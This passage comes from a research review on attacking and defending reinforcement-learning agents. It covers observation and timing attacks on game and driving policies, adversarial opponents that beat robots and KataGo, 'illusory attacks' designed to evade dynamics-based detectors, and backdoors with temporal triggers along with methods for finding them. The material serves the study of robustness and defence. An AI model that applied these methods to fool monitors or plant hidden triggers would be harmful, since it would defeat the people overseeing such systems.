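In Breakout, the attack cut a PPO agent's score from 427 to 6.9 when the attacker had access to the agent's network. Without that access, the attacker practised on a substitute agent and cut the score to 20, while the best competing attack cut it to 48. Against a DQN agent, an attack called TSGE was slightly stronger, leaving the agent with 6.4 points where this attack left 6.6.

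He and colleagues also attacked defended agents in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Each range in the table covers four agents, trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. PA-AD is an earlier attacker that is also trained by reinforcement learning. The last defence treats training as a game between the agent and an attacker.

| Defence | No attack | Single-step gradient attack | PA-AD | Adversarial Transformer |
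|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on perturbed screens | 17.9 to 21.0 | 16.1 to 19.2 | −7.4 to −4.6 | −12.1 to −8.0 |
| Smoothing | 18.9 to 20.2 | 17.4 to 20.0 | −8.1 to 1.3 | −9.5 to −1.5 |
| Game between agent and attacker | 18.0 to 19.5 | 16.0 to 17.4 | −7.4 to −5.5 | −9.7 to −4.2 |

The gradient attack had almost no effect on the defended agents, but they lost most games to either learned attacker. Most of the extra damage therefore came from training the attacker to reduce long-term reward. The transformer attacker's use of past perturbations added less damage, and the transformer was the strongest attacker against only 8 of the 12 defended agents.

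The attack's success also depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. In Seaquest, an undisturbed DQN agent scored 2,385. The attack reduced this to 360 after learning from recordings of very damaging attacks, but only to 2,326 after learning from random ones. The method can improve on moderately good examples, but it did not produce effective attacks from poor ones.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attacked driving policies by changing the timing of their inputs. These policies combine a camera image with readings such as speed and planned route. The attack, called Split Temporal Adversary, replaces the latest input from one sensor with that sensor's input from ten steps earlier. Every input is genuine, but the camera image and the other readings come from different moments.

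The attacker uses PPO to learn when to interfere and which sensor to delay. It receives the driver's inputs, the action the driver would normally take and the number of attacks remaining, and is rewarded only for causing a collision. It can attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. The table gives collision rates in dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. SAC is another actor-critic method, DARRL is a method for training robust drivers, and the last policy uses a vision-language model. The competing learned attack also chooses when to interfere, but it alters the content of the inputs.

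| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays, one sensor | Random delays, all sensors | Altered inputs | Split Temporal Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language model | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 62% |

The random delays serve as a control, which the first strategically-timed attack lacked. Against the PPO driver, random delays to one sensor did no measurable harm, and random delays to all sensors raised collisions from 6.8% to 12.0%. An attacker that learned when to delay and which sensor to delay raised them to 35.6% with fewer attacks. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of sensor choice. But against the vision-language model, the attacker could delay only the camera, so the difference between 0% and 62% must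 come from timing.

For DARRL, by contrast, altered inputs caused far more collisions than delays did, even though the method aims at robustness to worst-case observations. Xiong and Chang used their own reimplementation, so the weakness may not apply to the original. The attack on the PPO driver used 24 interventions per episode, about half of the maximum episode length, whereas a single well-timed error caused a crash in the racing simulator TORCS.

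### Perturbations that change slowly

Most defences assume that the attacker can choose a completely new perturbation at every step. Many real disturbances change more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which usually blows in a similar direction from one moment to the next. They define a temporally coupled perturbation p_t by two limits:

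$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

One limit restricts the perturbation's size, and a second restricts how much it can change in one step. The researchers usually set the second limit to a fifth of the first. A perturbation then needs ten steps to go from one extreme to the other, whereas an ordinary attacker can reverse it at every step.

Coupling limits an attacker to some of the sequences available to an ordinary attacker with the same size limit, so a perfect ordinary attacker would do at least as much damage. Yet agents trained to withstand ordinary attacks did badly against coupled ones. When Liang and colleagues loosened the coupling in attacks on WocaR-PPO, a leading defence based on worst-case estimates, the agent's reward rose.

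The ordinary attackers must not have found the best attack available to them. An attacker that learns from experience has to search a huge number of possible sequences, and coupling directs the search towards steady pushes, which can be hard to resist. A walking robot may recover from pushes that alternate between left and right, but a constant push to one side makes it lean further with every step. In the researchers' examples, the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side. It had seemed robust partly because its designers and testers had not found stronger attacks.

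Their defence, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), trains against a collection of attackers:

1. It keeps a set of agent policies and a set of attacker policies, and measures how each agent performs against each attacker.
2. It calculates an equilibrium for these sets, which is a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side would gain by changing its mixture.
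3. It trains a new agent against attackers drawn from their mixture, and a new attacker against agents drawn from theirs.
4. It adds both to the sets and repeats the process.

Alternating training uses only the latest attacker, so an agent may forget how to handle an earlier one. Keeping the whole set of attackers discourages this. Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD approaches an equilibrium in problems with a fixed number of discrete actions and a limited number of steps. Their experiments used robots with continuous actions, which the proof does not cover.

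Each finished agent faced newly trained attackers on five simulated robots. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. When attackers altered the actions of Humanoid, the most complex robot, GRAD's advantage was 17% for ordinary attacks and 40% for coupled ones. One of the alternatives in the observation tests also trained against coupled attackers, but by the usual method of alternating between training the agent and the attacker, so exposure to coupled attacks is unlikely to explain all of GRAD's advantage. The main drawback is that GRAD may have to train many agents and attackers before it converges.

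### Stronger tests and guarantees

If a better attacker can show that a seemingly robust agent is fragile, the number and variety of attackers in a test matter as much as the score. *ARB4WM* warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers evaluate it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines smoothing and related defences, used 2,328 learned attackers for each method and environment, whereas earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. The researchers used many versions of three attack methods and trained the attackers separately for each victim. A score from this test is stronger evidence of robustness than the same score against a few dozen attackers, but it is still an upper limit on worst-case performance.

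*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes certification, which aims for a guarantee, from empirical defences, which improve robustness through training but do not prove how well the agent will do. A certified lower bound holds for every attacker within the stated limits, including those nobody has trained. It does not cover attackers who exceed those limits.

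Training against the strongest attacker available can also prevent an agent from learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations build up over an episode, so an overly strong attack can make the task effectively unsolvable. In the corridor with its goal at cell 30, an agent without memory would earn no reward if the attacker misled it on every approach. However, an attack that is too weak teaches the agent little about resisting stronger ones.

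Alternating training is still a standard baseline. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing robust agents, includes the version with smoothing and keeps the 2021 perturbation limits for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

### Checking observations against the dynamics

An agent might also detect an attack and stop, or hand control to a person. For example, it can learn a model of the dynamics from normal operation and check whether each new observation could plausibly follow from the last observation and action. In the corridor, a jump from cell 28 to cell 31 would reveal the attack at once. With noisy sensors, a single unlikely observation may be only weak evidence of an attack, so a detector can add up the evidence over many steps and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

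In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested a detector of this kind on four simulated control tasks, with its threshold set to give false alarms in 3% of cases. The detector caught ordinary attacks nearly every time, including learned attacks of the type Zhang and colleagues had developed. It was most useful against large perturbations, where other defences were less effective. When perturbations were limited to a size of 0.05, adding random noise to drown them out improved performance under attack by 61%, and training against a learned attacker improved it by 10%. With a limit of 0.2, the improvements fell to 15% and 8%.

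The researchers then built illusory attacks, which aim to pass the check. The attacker minimises the victim's reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_\nu\big) \le \epsilon$$

ρ is the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν is the distribution the victim experiences under attack ν. The KL divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two apart. If it is zero, the distributions are identical, and no detector that sees only these sequences can do better than guessing.

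A one-step example shows how staying hidden weakens an attack. An environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0 but makes the victim see state 1 twice as often as it should. A hidden attacker always shows the wrong state in state 1, but only half the time in state 2. The victim then sees state 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, as it would without an attack, and its expected reward is 1/6.

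An attacker that interferes over many steps can show the agent an entirely false episode. Suppose an agent starts at either end of the corridor with equal probability and must reach cell 30. When the agent starts at cell 0, the attacker shows it cell 60. The agent steps left and sees cell 59, then 58, and so on, while it is actually pushing against the wall at cell 0. Both starting points are normal, and every displayed move fits the dynamics. Franzmeyer and colleagues built their undetectable attacks this way, using symmetries in each task to choose a false starting point and the true dynamics to continue from it. They also trained attackers whose false sequences could differ from normal ones by a small, controlled amount.

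The detector rarely noticed these trained illusory attacks. Ordinary attacks did more damage without a detector, but illusory attacks did more when the researchers counted detected attacks as harmless. That assumption favours illusory attacks, because detection does not always come in time and the agent may have no safe alternative. The attacker also needs to know the dynamics well enough to simulate them.

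Ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether each system behaved like the normal one they had seen earlier. They identified ordinary attacks with high accuracy, but called illusory attacks suspicious about as often as they did normal videos. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Passing a dynamics check is harder than hiding a perturbation in one image. He et al. report that their transformer attack evaded two detectors, but both judged states individually. In their Breakout tests, this attack left a DQN agent with 6.6 points, while PIA, an attack that has to keep its observations close to normal transitions, left it with 35. Attackers can also delay sensor data. Xiong and Chang explain that driving systems usually match inputs by their timestamps, which an attacker may falsify, without checking that the contents belong to the same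 moment. They tested no detector, but a dynamics check might detect the camera image jumping back ten steps when a delay begins. If the delay then continued without interruption, the camera stream alone would look normal again, and the detector would have to compare it with the speed readings.

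## Attack experiments with opponents and hidden triggers

An attacker who falsifies an agent's observations or alters its actions needs access to the channel between the agent and its environment. An opponent in the same game does not need that access, because its legal moves determine part of what the agent sees. Every observation is genuine, and the harm comes from the situations the opponent creates. An attacker who can influence the agent's training can also plant a harmful response that stays dormant until a particular sequence of events occurs.

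### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had been trained by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The researchers kept each victim's policy fixed and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights.

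In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the trained attacker played the blocker but never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins, runner sees it | Blocker's wins, runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
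| Trained attacker | 86% | At most 1% |

The attacker therefore wins by affecting what the runner sees and hardly obstructs the runner. This also explains why hiding a hostile opponent from the runner at the critical steps helped the runner so much in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the victims' activations in games against a normal opponent and used it to measure how probable their activations were in other games. The attacker produced the least probable activations. But an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable and won less than 1% of its games in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The attacker must therefore have found particular unfamiliar positions that make the runner fall, since unfamiliar activations alone are evidently not enough.

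The runner's network has no memory, so the attacker's earlier moves affect it only through the current positions and movements of the two bodies. The fall takes many steps, but the experiment gives no evidence of a unit of behaviour longer than one step. It does show that self-play had not prepared the runner for an opponent on the floor.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner up.

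### A trap in Go that takes a hundred moves

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so their vulnerability might have come from limited skill. Go programs are a harder test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

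In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which the researchers blocked with a hand-written rule. Training against the protected version produced the cyclic attack and took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Although this attacker loses to amateurs, it won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits.

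An expert on the team analysed one of the attacker's wins. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the attacker started a small group that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74, it used that group to help surround KataGo's stones, and over about the next hundred moves it led KataGo to form a group that closed into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and the attacker captured the ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

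More search helps KataGo, but the attacker can partly compensate by setting deeper traps. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape in games where it searched less, and 8.4 moves after in games where it searched more. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### What KataGo misjudges

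To isolate the error, Wang and colleagues altered one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Without any search, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. A few channels in layer 26 also differed sharply across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, and they showed no unusual difference between boards where the ring was already broken.

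These channels are linked to the error, but Wang and colleagues caution that the cause may lie in earlier layers. The researchers did not edit the channels to see whether the evaluation would recover, whereas the Sokoban studies did edit path channels.

KataGo makes the error on a single, artificially constructed board, so it can misjudge the ring without having processed the moves that formed it. Although the attack extends over a hundred moves, KataGo's mistake is about a shape. The losses are therefore weak evidence about whether it tracks a group of stones from one move to the next. They do show that its value estimate, which is supposed to summarise the rest of the game, can miss a capture only a few moves away.

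It is still not known why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network learned a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. For example, a method that passes counts of empty points from stone to stone might count the same points more than once when the stones form a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on defences, Wu adds that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to them. There are also a huge number of different ring positions. On this view, each new attacker finds one or two of many flaws by chance, and nothing pushes it to find the rest.

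### Attempts to defend Go programs

If Wu is right, training KataGo on example ring positions should teach it to handle those positions but leave it as vulnerable to other rings as before. This is largely what happened. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won none of 400 games against a network that was trained this way and used 1,600 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

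Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often newly trained cyclic attackers won.

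| Defence | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when the network had 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the victim could beat all the earlier attackers, and a new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But that new attacker needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the victim.

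The transformer result is evidence against convolution as the cause of the weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an agent that only plays against copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They did not test this by training a comparable program without self-play.

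They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Here the right move does depend on the history of the game. Wu reports that changing the version of the repetition rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions. The version almost never matters in normal play, so Wu's best guess is that the network did not learn to recognise when it does.

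*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The original cyclic attacker won 23.9% of games against this network and 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. Each network played 720 games, all starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. Both networks had learned from human games, and the researchers did not train a new attacker against either, so the result is compatible with the failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

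Their other test is more directly relevant to time. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board, and the outcome can depend on stones far away. Ju and colleagues trained a probe on each network's activations to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The probe was 80.0% accurate for the mixed network and 59.2% accurate for the convolutional one, so the mixed network holds more information about how a long sequence of moves will end. But it could get that information by detecting which stones lie along the ladder's path, without representing the moves themselves as the Sokoban networks do.

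KataGo's public training run was still under way in April 2026, when it added a new, larger network. The published defence studies predate that network, so they don't show how it would fare against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. For now, defending against a known attack is easy, but no defence that Tseng and colleagues tried withstood new attacks.

### Triggers spread over time

Unlike KataGo's weaknesses, which are accidental, a backdoor is a weakness that someone plants during or after training. The agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, then switches to harmful behaviour. The simplest trigger is a visible mark on one input, but for an agent that acts over time, the trigger can also be several observations or an opponent's sequence of moves. In a competitive game, for instance, a backdoored agent may play well until its opponent makes a particular series of movements,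 then switch to actions that make it lose.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted backdoors in a recurrent DQN agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud. Each trigger was a relationship between values at four to six successive steps, and each backdoor was meant to disrupt scheduling for three to seven steps before it returned to normal.

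Without a trigger, the agents earned on average 97.8% as much reward as a normally trained agent (the "clean data accuracy"). Performance fell after 97.5% of triggers (the attack success rate). An operator who checked only average performance would therefore notice little. Yu and colleagues argue that their backdoor would also withstand common defences, but they report no experiments that test this.

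Many of those defences come from image classification and examine one input at a time. Some overlay an input with other content and check whether the network's output stays suspiciously fixed, while others search for a small pattern that changes the output on any input. Neither approach works when each value is ordinary by itself and only the relationship between successive values matters. Testing whole sequences requires far more tests. If each step can take ten values, there are ten possible single inputs but a million possible six-step sequences.

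A backdoor like this has the same three parts as an option, with the trigger as the condition for starting. Yu and colleagues found that the length of the disruptions matched the intended length by an average of between 93% and 100%. The agent must also remember earlier steps, because the last observation alone does not contain the trigger. This need for memory makes the backdoor stronger evidence of structure over time than anything in the Go or robot experiments.

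This is still not proof of an internal "attack mode" that lasts for the whole disruption. The agent could check at every step whether a trigger occurred recently, and its bad assignments lengthen the visible queues, which may prompt more bad assignments. The structure also comes from the attacker's interference with training, so it shows what a recurrent network can learn, not what ordinary reward training produces. But backdoored agents would make good test cases for any method for finding options in a trained network, because their designers know when the behaviour should start and stop.

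### Searching for triggers

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat the search for a trigger as a planning problem. Their program plays the part of the opponent in a simulator and looks for a sequence of actions that makes the suspect agent fail:

1. From a given state, it tries an opponent action and lets the agent respond.
2. It scores the action by the agent's losses, including the worst that it has found further along:

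$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow r^{-} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

3. It picks further actions to try, some at random and the rest close to the most damaging one so far.
4. It replays the most damaging sequences and keeps those that reliably cause failure.

The formula has the same form as the Q-learning target, except that r⁻ is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. In step 3, "close" means closer to the most damaging action than to any other action already tried. If the program has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a single control, and 0.5 did the most harm, it picks the next action between 0.35 and 0.7, so the search becomes finer around damaging actions.

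Chen and colleagues tested the method on two types of simulated robot and a mobile phone network controller, with backdoors that responded to their triggers often, sometimes or rarely. The table shows the share of 500 searches that found a valid trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a separate agent to find triggers.

| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
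|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, often responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Planning helps most when triggers are hard to activate. In Ant, random movement activated the backdoor so often that PolicyCleanse barely improved on random movement. Even the best method missed about a quarter of the most elusive triggers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search can never rule out a rare trigger.

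Once the program has found some triggers, it can also protect the agent during play. When an opponent's action falls in a region marked as dangerous, the program simulates several possible responses and replaces the agent's action with the best one. For the robots, each replacement requires 500 simulated futures of four steps, or 2,000 simulated steps in total. In Humanoid, the agent's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. In Ant, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with the program's 31.3%.

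The Humanoid figure is also higher than the 47.0% that an agent without a backdoor achieved. Removing a backdoor should at most restore normal play, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra planning, which would also help an agent without a backdoor.

Plan2Cleanse needs no access to the agent's weights or training data, but it needs a simulator that can start from the current state and predict the agent's rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that short simulations can tolerate moderate errors. Recurrent agents are also harder to simulate, because whether a trigger is in progress may depend on the network's hidden state. A simulator that restores only the visible state would then test a different situation from the one the agent is in.

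Plan2Cleanse's search found no triggers in agents without backdoors. Yet Gleave and colleagues made such agents fail in very similar robot games by using opponents trained for 20 million steps. A longer Plan2Cleanse search might also find these weaknesses, since it looks for any sequence of actions that reliably makes the agent fail. Finding one would be useful before deploying the agent, but would not show whether someone planted the weakness or it arose from ordinary training.
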